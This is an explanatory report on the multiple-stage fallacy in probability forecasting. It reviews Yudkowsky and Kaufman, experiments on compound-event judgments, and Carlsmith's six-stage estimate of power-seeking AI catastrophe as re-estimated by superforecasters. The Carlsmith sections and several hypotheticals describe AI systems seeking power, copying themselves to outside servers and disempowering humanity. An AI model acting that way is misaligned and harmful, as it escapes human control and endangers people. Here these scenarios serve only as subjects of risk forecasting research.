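In early 2016 Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a misleadingly low probability for the event. He attributes the fallacy to three errors.

One error is failing to condition on the earlier stages. A forecaster judging whether Trump would win at the party convention should have imagined a Trump who had already won a series of states. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of getting through the last two, while Silver's numbers implied 25%.

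That difference explains only part of the low forecast, because replacing 25% with 74% raises the original estimate only from 1.6% to 4.6%. To reach the 10% to 15% that Silver later preferred, each of the first four stages would also have needed a probability of about 61% to 67% instead of 50%.

Another error is to treat every stage as necessary when other paths lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky doesn't think this played a large part in Silver's forecast.

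The remaining error is avoiding extreme probabilities. If an event with a 90% probability is split into 20 stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99.5%. A forecaster who thinks 99.5% is overconfident and gives each stage 95% will end up with 36%. Caution at every stage can produce an overconfident final answer. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is greatest for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, and adds that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more stages.

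### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied probabilities to estimate whether cryonics would work. Cryonics companies freeze people who have died, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional. For instance, he had thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to create one would probably have very cheap computers. He said he had left out other paths because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also said he had not been looking for a low number, since he had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

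Kaufman accepts that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages as vividly as if they had really happened, and that this is a reason to trust staged estimates less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of Kaufman's own figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If he were, one explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. A forecaster would have to work through such explanations for every later stage.

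Kaufman still considers the method good, because it makes people think through the steps and can protect them from overoptimistic plans. He notes that businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will become customers. If 1,000 people visit a website, 200 of them put something in their basket and 50 of those pay, the conversion rate is 20% × 25%, or 5%. These probabilities are conditional because the company counts only the people who reached each step. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable counts of how many powerful AI systems have turned on people, or how many of those succeeded.

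In another comment, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped run, said the top forecasters there had used the method "all the time". The participant did not recall anyone thinking it inaccurate. This is only one person's recollection, and those forecasters mostly answered short-range questions, where they could learn from their mistakes.

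Kaufman objects that two examples can't show whether the method helps or hurts in general. Several commenters disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets critics dismiss a staged estimate without identifying a mistake in it. Multiplying the stage probabilities is valid because it only applies the chain rule.

### A calculation with two possible worlds

A simple example shows how much failing to condition can matter. Suppose an outcome requires four stages, and the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening in a favourable world and a 10% chance in an unfavourable one, and the stages are independent within either world. The forecaster doesn't know which world she is in.

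Before anything has happened, every stage has an average probability of 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The correct answer is the average of the probabilities in the two worlds:

P(all four stages) = 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.328

This is about 33%, more than five times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster uses conditional probabilities, because each stage that happens is evidence that she is in the favourable world.

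| Stage | Probability of the favourable world, given the earlier stages | Correct probability of the stage | Probability without conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 50% |
| All four | | 33% | 6.25% |

The relative error grows with the number of stages. With six stages, as in Silver's forecast, the correct answer would be 27%, while multiplying the averages would give 1.6%. The error shrinks if the two worlds are more alike. With four stages and probabilities of 60% and 40%, the correct answer would be 7.8%, while multiplying the averages would give 6.3%.

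Conditioning on an earlier stage can lower the probability of a later one. An AI system's first attempt to seize computers might frighten governments into shutting down similar systems, which would make a later takeover less likely. A forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the risk.

### Supposing and learning

Even a forecaster who understands conditional probability may not adjust her estimates enough. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether supposing that an event happened affects people's judgments as much as learning that it did. They asked 60 Princeton students about Bill Clinton's results in closely contested states in the 1992 presidential election. One group saw his result in one state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in another. A second group only supposed the first result, and a third estimated the probability for the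 second state without any information about the first.

Students who learned the result gave an average estimate of 64%, compared with 53% for those who supposed it and 51% for those who did neither. Clinton in fact had the same result in both states in 60% of the pairs, so the students who supposed the result adjusted too little and those who learned it adjusted slightly too much. The students who supposed the result were about as accurate as someone who answered 50% every time.

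In two earlier experiments with decks of cards, Zhao and colleagues also found that people who learned a fact gave more accurate answers than those who supposed it, although the two groups' average estimates were almost the same. All three experiments were small and asked people to suppose only one fact at a time, whereas a staged estimate of AI risk may require a forecaster to suppose five.

In the Clinton experiment, supposing moved the average by 2 percentage points and learning moved it by 13. If the forecaster in the two-worlds example made only 2/13 of the correct adjustment at each stage, she would give the later stages about 55% or 56%. Her total would be about 9%, far below the correct 33%, even though she had tried to condition.

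### Correlated judgments and optional stages

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (AronT, 2023) argues that critics of staged estimates worry too much about omitted paths and too little about correlations between the stages. AronT thinks the outcome is often impossible or very unlikely unless nearly all the stages occur, and that most of the stages in Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk are necessary or nearly necessary in this way.

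He gives two reasons why forecasters underestimate the correlations. First, one general belief can influence several judgments. Someone who expects technology to advance gradually may doubt both that AI will be hard to control and that it could take over quickly. If AI does prove hard to control, gradual progress becomes less plausible, and she should raise her probability of a quick takeover. But when she only supposes that AI is hard to control, she may not question her belief in gradual progress.

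Second, people usually estimate AI risk because someone else has given a much higher or lower number. Suppose several stages happen, and a forecaster had thought each one unlikely while her opponent had thought it likely. She then has reason to trust him about the next stage, even if she doesn't understand why he was right. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money on three different companies' shares on three successive days. On the fourth day, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market, even if her reasons for each trade were unrelated.

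Suppose the forecaster gives each of four stages a 30% chance on her own view of AI, while her opponent gives each 80%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that he is right, so she should initially give each stage 40%. If the first three stages happen, the probability that he is right rises to 83% by Bayes' theorem, and her probability for the fourth stage should rise to 71%. Her correct estimate for all four stages happening is 8.8%, whereas multiplying four probabilities of 40% gives 2.6%.

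AronT notes that reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a high probability for one stage often gave high probabilities for others, though he warns against relying on the calculation behind this. The pattern suggests that general beliefs influence the answers, but it doesn't show that any reviewer failed to condition each stage on the earlier ones. He also says he has seen no good evidence for the common claim that multiplying stage probabilities leads to low estimates in practice.

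The opposing view is that forecasters often treat optional stages as required. For example, a forecaster might assume that an AI system must copy itself to outside computers before it can take over. She gives copying a 30% chance and catastrophe a 6% chance if copying happens, so her staged estimate is 1.8%. But the system might also take over from its developer's computers. If the probability of catastrophe without copying is 3%, the total is 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 3%, or 3.9%. Treating copying as necessary, when it only makes catastrophe more likely, cuts the estimate by more than half.

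The wording of the stages determines which problem is larger. Catastrophe could easily happen without a stage such as "an AI system copies itself to rented servers", but there are few ways it could happen without "somebody builds an AI capable of overpowering humanity". Forecasters can omit fewer paths by describing stages more broadly, but broad stages can still share causes. Even a small chance of catastrophe by another path matters when the chain's probability is low. If the chain has a 3% chance of leading to catastrophe, and there is a 2% chance of catastrophe when the chain breaks, the total probability is about 4.9%.

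### Chains that make risk look too high

The same errors can make catastrophe look too likely if a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which catastrophe requires all of several conditions, with that of Nate Soares, who argues that any one of several conditions could cause it. On Soares's approach, humanity is safe only if it avoids them all, so the multiplication estimates the probability of safety.

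A forecaster who feels unsure about everything and gives each of six stages a 50% chance can reach opposite conclusions, depending on which list of stages she uses. If the stages are steps towards disaster, multiplying them gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. If they are requirements for safety, multiplying them gives a 1.6% chance of safety, and therefore a 98.4% chance of catastrophe.

Failing to condition can also overstate the risk. Suppose safety has four requirements: developers understand their systems, test them properly and fix the problems they find, and governments enforce the rules. As in the two-worlds example, each has a 90% chance of being met in a careful world and a 10% chance in an equally likely careless one. Multiplying the four 50% averages gives a 6.25% chance of safety and so a 94% risk of catastrophe, while the correct figures are 33% and 67%.

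Safety may also not depend on meeting every listed requirement. If developers fail to notice that a system has dangerous aims, operators might still contain it. Assigning a middling probability to each requirement can make safety look too unlikely. If an airliner needed 1,000 parts to all work and each had a 99% chance of working, only about one flight in 23,000 would succeed. Real flights almost always succeed because most parts are far more reliable than that, and because engineers provide backups for many that can fail.

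Adding up the probabilities of overlapping paths also overstates risk. Suppose there are five paths to catastrophe, each with a 15% chance. Adding them gives 75%. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. If they share causes, that chance can be lower still. For instance, if a dangerous world and a safe one are equally likely, each path might have a 29% chance in the first and a 1% chance in the second, which averages 15%. The chance of at least one is then 43%.

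Adding the paths' probabilities is correct if no two paths can occur together. A forecaster could ensure this by asking which path will cause a catastrophe first, but she would then have to lower the probabilities of many paths, since another might come before them. A sum may be too high even when the paths don't overlap, because the search planners described earlier gave the separate exits probabilities that added up to much more than the probability they had given all the exits together.

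### Experiments on compound events

Psychologists call an event made up of several simpler ones a compound event. In their experiments, people who judge such an event directly tend to overestimate the probability of a long chain, which is the opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe one set of choices:

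| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, returning the marble each time | 48% |
| Drawing a red marble once from a bag with 50% red marbles | 50% |
| Drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, returning the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven red marbles in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red marble in seven tries. Both times they chose the less likely event. Bar-Hillel concluded that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one will, because they stay too close to the probabilities of the individual events. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from one number and adjust it too little. They suggest that this bias makes people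 too optimistic about plans, which need many things to go right, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail in many ways.

Later studies found the same overestimation of conjunctions with other tasks. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed people three spinners and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black area. In some versions, the spinners represented a leak from a waste site, a person's exposure to the chemicals and the resulting illness, much like the stages of a risk assessment. Fewer than half of the participants consistently judged the whole event to be no more likely than its least likely part. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) found that people's strategies varied with the situation, but all of the strategies led to overestimates.

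People seem to overestimate the chance that two events will both happen, even when they have experience with each event. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch marbles being drawn from five boxes, then estimate the chances of single draws and pairs of draws. The students overestimated the pairs by an average of 18 percentage points. After more practice they ranked the pairs more accurately, but the average overestimate was still 17 points. In a second experiment, reminders of the single probabilities reduced the overestimate.

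Nilsson and colleagues found that a weighted average predicted most students' answers better than multiplication did. Their average gives the less likely part a weight of 80% and the more likely part 20%. For independent parts with probabilities of 50% and 80%, this gives 56%, while the correct answer is 40%.

Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, asked people about an imaginary production line with four independent steps. Some questions gave the probability of an error at each step and asked for the probability of at least one error in the product. Others gave the probability that each step would go well and asked for the probability of a perfect product. People seemed to understand roughly how the probabilities should combine, but except in the simplest cases they added or averaged instead of multiplying. These shortcuts can work well.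 For error probabilities of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, adding gives 8%, close to the correct answer of 7.8%. Adding becomes less accurate as the probabilities rise.

Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) propose a simpler strategy in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*. They suggest that most people judge a conjunction by starting from the probability of its less likely part and moving up or down by a partly random amount. For a disjunction, they start from the more likely part. Starting from the less likely part is often reasonable for a conjunction of two events. If one friend plays football 20% of the time and another 85% of the time, independently of each other, both play 17% of the time, which is close to 20%. The shortcut would work poorly for a long chain, since the least likely of Silver's six stages was 50% likely and the product of all six was 1.6%.

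These results complicate the case against staged estimates. In an early study by Robert Wyer, which Nilsson and colleagues review, people's direct estimates for pairs of attributes were systematically higher than the products of their estimates for the separate attributes. If the same happens for AI catastrophe, a forecaster's staged estimate will be lower than her direct one, but the direct estimate could be the mistaken one. It was in the experiments with marbles and spinners, but the parts there were independent and had known probabilities. Participants therefore didn't have to estimate each part's probability or judge how the parts depended on one another, which are the two main difficulties of a staged forecast about AI.

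### Whether more stages lower the product

No experiment appears to have shown that splitting the same event into more stages lowers the product of people's answers. *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024) provides the closest evidence, from studies of how ordinary people decide civil lawsuits. To win, a plaintiff may have to prove several separate points, such as that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused harm. In one study, participants read cases with either two or four such points and estimated the probabilities. Their answers changed with the strength of the evidence but not with the number of points. Across four studies, most people averaged the strength of the evidence, and fewer than 10% multiplied.

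If people give each point about the same probability regardless of how many points there are, the product falls as points are added. Two points at 70% each give 49%, and four give 24%. But this is an inference from Irvine's results, and it doesn't show that the lower number is wrong, because the plaintiff has to prove more in a case with four points.

When people judge a chain directly, more steps can make it more attractive. Fischhoff cites a 1969 experiment by Paul Slovic, who offered people gambles with equal chances of winning. They were much more willing to play when winning required four fairly likely events than when it required one unlikely event. For a 10% chance of winning, each of the four events would need a probability of about 56%.

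To test the multiple-stage fallacy directly, researchers could randomly assign forecasters to split the same event into three, six or twelve stages, ask them for the conditional probability of each stage, and multiply the answers themselves. They would need to repeat this for many events with known outcomes, some likely and some unlikely, to tell whether the products fell as the number of stages rose and whether the lower products were less accurate.

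## Random error as a common cause of both distortions

Random error can make a direct estimate of a catastrophe's probability too high and a staged estimate too low. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors when they recall the cases on which they base a judgment. Some of these errors raise an estimate and others lower it, but in this model, together they pull estimates towards 50%.

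### How random errors bias an average

Suppose a woman estimates how often it rains by recalling 100 days and counting the rainy ones. She misreads each day with probability d, counting a dry day as rainy or a rainy day as dry. If it rained on five of the days and d is 0.1, she counts an average of 4.5 of the rainy days, but also 9.5 of the 95 dry ones. Her average estimate is therefore 14%, almost three times the correct 5%. Most of her errors raise the count because she has far more dry days to misread than rainy ones.

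In general, if a proportion p of the cases contain the event, she counts 1 − d of those cases correctly and d of the others by mistake:

average estimate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

As long as d is below 0.5, random error raises average estimates of probabilities below 50% and lowers those of probabilities above it. This regressive error is largest at the extremes. With d = 0.1, an impossible event gets an average estimate of 10% and a certain one gets 90%. Asking more people doesn't remove this bias, because the average of a large group converges on the biased figure.

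Nobody has memories of an AI catastrophe to count, but Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) suggest in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people can also generate cases by imagining an event repeatedly. A forecaster might imagine many possible futures and count those in which AI causes a catastrophe. Here, p is the estimate she would give if she made no counting errors. It equals the true risk only if the futures she imagines are representative.

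### Lists of parts and added details

Random error can produce subadditivity without the changes in support that support theory assumes, because each separate estimate of an unlikely part adds its own upward error. Suppose an event with probability p consists of n parts, no two of which can occur together. The average estimates for the parts add up to (1 − 2d)p + nd, while the average estimate for the whole is (1 − 2d)p + d. The gap is (n − 1)d, so it grows with the number of parts. With d = 0.1, the average estimate for an event with a 20% probability is 26%. If the event has four parts with a 5% probability each, the average estimate for each part is 14%, and the total is 56%.

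For two opposite outcomes, the errors cancel and the average total is 100%, as most studies have found. For four outcomes that cover every possibility, the total should be 100% plus 2d. The Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164% would require a d of 0.32. The estimates for natural causes of death, 58% for the whole and 73% for three parts, would require a d of only 0.075. The search planners' estimates are harder to explain. Both groups judged five parts, so the gap between parts and whole should have been about the same, but it was 53 percentage points for the exits and 25 for the segments. The groups were small, and one may have made more errors than the other.

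In the model, conjunction errors come from random variation between judgments. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 futures, of which five contain an AI takeover and four contain a takeover that begins with stolen passwords. With d = 0.1, her estimates average 14% for any takeover and 13.2% for one that begins with stolen passwords, which is the correct order. But individual estimates typically differ from these averages by about three percentage points. If the errors in the two judgments are independent, she will rate the longer description as more likely about 38% of the time.

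This rate can't exceed 50% in the basic model, yet 85% of students made the mistake about Linda. Costello and Watts attribute the highest rates to confusing features of the original task, since studies without those features usually find rates of 50% or less. The basic model also can't explain why a group's average can be higher for a conjunction than for one of its parts, as it was for the invasion of Poland. Costello and Watts later assumed that people make more errors when judging conjunctions, which raises low estimates further.

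### Direct and staged estimates of AI risk

Nobody appears to have tested the model on forecasts of AI catastrophe, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. The table assumes that d is 0.1, that the catastrophe requires six equally likely stages, and that errors at different stages are independent.

| True risk | True probability of each stage | Average answer for each stage | Average direct estimate | Average staged estimate |
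|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 30% | 34% | 10% | 0.15% |
| 1.6% | 50% | 50% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 61% | 59% | 14% | 4% |
| 53% | 90% | 82% | 52.5% | 30% |
| 90% | 98.3% | 88.6% | 82% | 48% |

If the true risk is 5%, the direct estimate is almost three times too high and the staged estimate is only slightly too low. If the true risk is 53%, the direct estimate is nearly right and the staged estimate is far too low. In this example, the staged estimate is closer to the truth, in percentage points, when the risk is below roughly 18%, but a forecaster would have to know the risk already to use that fact.

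The direct estimate is higher in every row because a staged count requires more positive readings to include a future. A future where the catastrophe happens is included in a direct count after one correct reading, but in a staged count only after six. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, at least one stage fails, so a staged count includes that future only if the forecaster misreads the failed stage and gets a positive reading for all the others. Random error would therefore produce a gap between the two estimates at any level of risk, so the gap does not show which estimate is wrong.

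Multiplying stage estimates that contain regressive error gives a result that is too low when the stages are likelier than 50% and too high when they are less likely. In a chain that mixes the two, each unlikely stage affects the result more. The error raises a 10% stage to 18%, almost doubling it, but lowers a 90% stage only to 82%. In a chain with one stage at 10% and six at 90%, the errors nearly cancel, and the average staged estimate is 5.5% when the true probability is 5.3%.

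The average staged estimate also falls as the number of stages rises. For a true risk of 5%, the model gives 6.1% with three equal stages, 4.0% with six and 2.1% with twelve. Yudkowsky describes the same process when he warns that people avoid extreme probabilities. A d of about 0.045 would turn the 99.5% in his example into 95%.

The low estimates in the 2022 tournament are a serious objection to using d = 0.1 for everyone. With that error rate, no average can fall below 10%, but the median superforecaster gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance. Superforecasters must either make far fewer errors or reach such numbers in some other way. If d were 0.003 for every question, six stages at 90% would multiply to about 52% instead of 53%, so random error would cause almost no distortion. Their error rate could still be higher for unfamiliar conditional questions than for extinction itself. The model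 fits the public more easily, since their average estimates in the polls described earlier started at 13.5% and 24%.

Someone who knew d could solve the formula for p, but for small risks the answer depends heavily on d. An average direct estimate of 14% implies a risk of 7.1% if d is 0.08 and 2.6% if d is 0.12.

### Tests with weather forecasts

Costello and Watts tested the model by combining people's judgments so that the errors should cancel. They asked 83 people how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland. Under the rules of probability, the estimates for "cloudy" and "cold" should add up to the same total as those for "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". Each total combines two judgments, so both should contain the same amount of error. The two totals differed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, even though people committed the conjunction fallacy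 in 49% of cases.

A second experiment, with 66 students, included combinations of estimates in which the errors should not fully cancel. For example, the probabilities of "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" add up to the probability of "cold", but the sum involves one more judgment than the single estimate, so it should be too high by d. Four such combinations were too high by 23 to 27 points, which suggests that d was about 0.25. Two others, which should have been too high by 2d, were too high by 49 and 53 points. Students with a higher estimated d committed the conjunction fallacy more often (correlation 0.57).

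These results are hard to explain if people judge only by resemblance, because their errors would not then be expected to cancel. But the cancellation was not perfect. In the second experiment, two combinations that should each have averaged zero instead averaged −3.9 and 3.8 points, and only their combined average was close to zero.

Studies of other topics provide some evidence too. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, report that the rule tested in the first experiment also holds on average for predictions of political and economic events, which resemble AI forecasts more than predictions of Irish weather do. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found that people overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones on questions whose correct answers researchers could calculate.

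### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues propose that people correctly count the cases they imagine but adjust the result because they have so few. If k of N imagined cases contain the event, the estimate is (k + β)/(N + 2β), where β represents a prior belief about which probabilities are common. If β is 1 and a forecaster imagines eight futures, none of which ends in catastrophe, her estimate is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%, instead of zero.

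On average, this gives the same formula as random error, with d = β/(N + 2β), or 0.1 in the example. But here the pull towards 50% is a sensible precaution, since eight imagined futures cannot show that a catastrophe is impossible. The pull makes a person's estimates more accurate overall if her prior roughly matches the probabilities she encounters, though it can still lead her to greatly overstate the chance of a rare event.

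The two accounts differ on conditional probabilities, which staged estimates are built from. In the noise model, someone judging how likely ice is on a frosty day can misread both whether a day was icy and whether it was frosty. In the Bayesian sampler, the person considers only frosty days and adjusts the answer as for any other probability. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 59 people, using pairs of closely related descriptions such as "icy" and "frosty". They examined eight combinations of answers that should average zero if the noise model is right. Seven differed from zero in the directions the Bayesian sampler predicts.

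The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 of the 59 participants, and of 52 of the 84 in another experiment with less closely related events. The evidence was weaker for each person's individual answers, which the noise model fit as well or better if the researchers allowed people to draw on large numbers of cases.

The Bayesian sampler and the noise model give the same average staged estimate when the stages are independent, but different ones when one stage makes the next more likely. In the earlier example with two possible worlds, the first stage has a 50% chance and the second has an 82% chance if the first happens, so the correct product is 41%. With d = 0.1, the Bayesian sampler gives about 38% and the noise model about 35%.

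### Quantum probability models

*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) uses the mathematics of quantum theory but does not claim that the brain is a quantum device. It represents a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction or a plane. The closer the arrow lies to an answer, the more probable that answer seems. Considering one question moves the arrow, which can change the person's answer to the next question.

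In a simplified version of the Linda problem, suppose the arrow lies 30 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", with 50 degrees between the two answers. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of its angle from the arrow, so "bank teller" alone gets 3%. Someone who considers "feminist" first gives it 75%, and the arrow moves to "feminist". "Bank teller" is now 50 degrees away and gets 41%. The conjunction therefore gets 0.75 × 0.41, or 31%, far more than the 3% for "bank teller" alone.

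*Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set of judgments. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 1,162 people each gave 78 probabilities for Donald Trump or Joe Biden winning particular states. In 37% of cases, people rated a conjunction as more likely than both of its parts, which the original quantum model rules out. Their separate probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state added up to more than 100% in 72% of cases. Support theory, the noise model and the Bayesian sampler all predict that the probabilities of two opposite outcomes will add up to 100% on average.

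Huang and colleagues can account for these results with a new model, the quantum sequential sampler, which adds sampling and response errors to the quantum approach and outperformed the Bayesian sampler on their data. But Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, caution that other researchers have yet to establish how widely the excessive totals for two outcomes occur. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, show that non-quantum models can reproduce question order effects and the conjunction fallacy if answering a question can change a person's state of mind.

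| Finding | Support theory | Noise model | Bayesian sampler | Quantum models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates for several parts exceed the estimate for the whole | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it | Explain it |
| Listing parts within one question changes the estimate | Explains rises only | Does not explain it | Explains it only if the list affects which cases come to mind | Explain it |
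| Estimates for two opposite outcomes average more than 100% | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Only the quantum sequential sampler explains it |

Language models may make fewer of these errors than people. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found human-like patterns in the models of the time. Imannezhad and colleagues later gave the election questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and asked it to imitate 553 of the human participants. Its probabilities for opposite outcomes added up to almost exactly 100%. It never rated a conjunction as more likely than both of its parts, though it sometimes rated a conjunction as more likely than one of them.

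### What random error leaves out

Failing to condition is a separate mistake that removing random error would not correct. In the example with two possible worlds, the forecaster who ignored the earlier stages gave every stage 50%. Regressive error leaves 50% unchanged, so her average result would be too low by the same amount for any value of d.

The noise model also doesn't account for what people learn from a story, which changes p itself. Someone who reads about AI-designed crop diseases and raises her p from 3% to 3.75% would, with d = 0.1, raise her average estimate from 12.4% to 13%. Random error makes the effect of learning look slightly smaller. It can't produce a rise on its own if she answers the same question before and after reading, because both answers contain the same average error.

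A story could also raise the estimate by changing which futures she imagines. If she has just read about a takeover, she may imagine several more like it and count them all correctly, but the futures she imagines would no longer be a fair sample of what she believes could happen.

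## Carlsmith's six premises and the forecasters who re-estimated them

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six stages. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds AI safety research. His is the most closely examined staged estimate of AI risk. More than 30 other people have since given their own probabilities for his stages, and their answers can help show whether splitting the question lowers the result.

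### The six stages

The event being forecast is an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith considers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. These systems, labeled "advanced systems" in the table, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier stages having happened.

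| Stage | Probability | A reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and tests may reveal the rest |
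| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act in time |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | People may still contain them |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. When he used the highest probability he considered reasonable for each premise, the product rose to about 40%.

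In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Carlsmith added a note to the report that put his overall estimate above 10%. The note gives no new stage probabilities, but small increases would have been enough. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, doubles the product.

### Carlsmith's checks for bias

Carlsmith accepts that all three errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy could affect his estimate. He describes the product as a lower bound because his stages leave out some paths to catastrophe. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In an online discussion of the report, he said the omitted paths made up no more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%.

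He defends the method by arguing that a direct estimate can hide how many things must happen before a catastrophe. That bias in direct estimates does not show that his method is better.

As a check, he also estimated the risk in three stages. He gave a 65% chance that advanced systems would become possible, 35% that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and 20% that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, slightly lower than his earlier estimate. If splitting the question into more stages had lowered his estimate, using fewer should have raised it.

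However, this is a weak test, because Carlsmith already knew his answer to the longer version, tried to keep his numbers consistent and admits he had got used to thinking in six stages. His other check has the same problem. He reworded the stages as ways for things to go well and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Each probability in that version is exactly 100% minus the original, so his numbers are coherent, but a framing effect could have shaped the original figures and carried over to the new ones. A better test would give each version to a different group of people.

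The reversed wording can change how a number looks. One reader commented on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. The reader thought this was "an awful lot of confidence".

Carlsmith also saw a reason for a lower estimate. The whole argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities, but only roughly, and he had no way to measure either distortion.

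### The superforecasters' estimates

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. In September 2022, 21 of them, including ten with expertise in AI, gave their probabilities without seeing one another's. They then debated on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and the group made its last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

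| Stage | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' medians, September 2022 | Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
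| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most about the last three stages. They expected people to build dangerous systems but also to stop them. The product of their probabilities for the first three stages was 42%, twice his 21%, while for the last three it was 0.5%, one-fiftieth of his 25%.

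Faster AI progress since 2023 gives the panel little reason to raise the product of its estimates, which would rise only from 0.21% to 0.26% even if the first stage were certain. Part of the disagreement is also about ethics, since the sixth stage concerns how bad it would be for AI systems to take humanity's place in control, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. If the panel used his 95% for that stage instead of its own 40%, its product would be 0.5%.

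The panel's forecasts made Carlsmith somewhat less confident in his own view, but he did not move far towards them. The forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future.

### Multiplying medians

In the May 2023 results, the product of the stage medians is about a fifth of the panel's overall estimate. This looks like evidence that stages push estimates down, but the median for each stage can come from a different person. The product of the medians may not match any individual's forecast, and it can be higher or lower than the median of the individual products. Two invented examples with three forecasters and two stages show both possibilities:

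| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% × 10% = 9% | 90% × 20% = 18% |
| Ben | 10% × 90% = 9% | 20% × 90% = 18% |
| Cara | 50% × 50% = 25% | 20% × 20% = 4% |
| Product of the medians | 50% × 50% = 25% | 20% × 20% = 4% |
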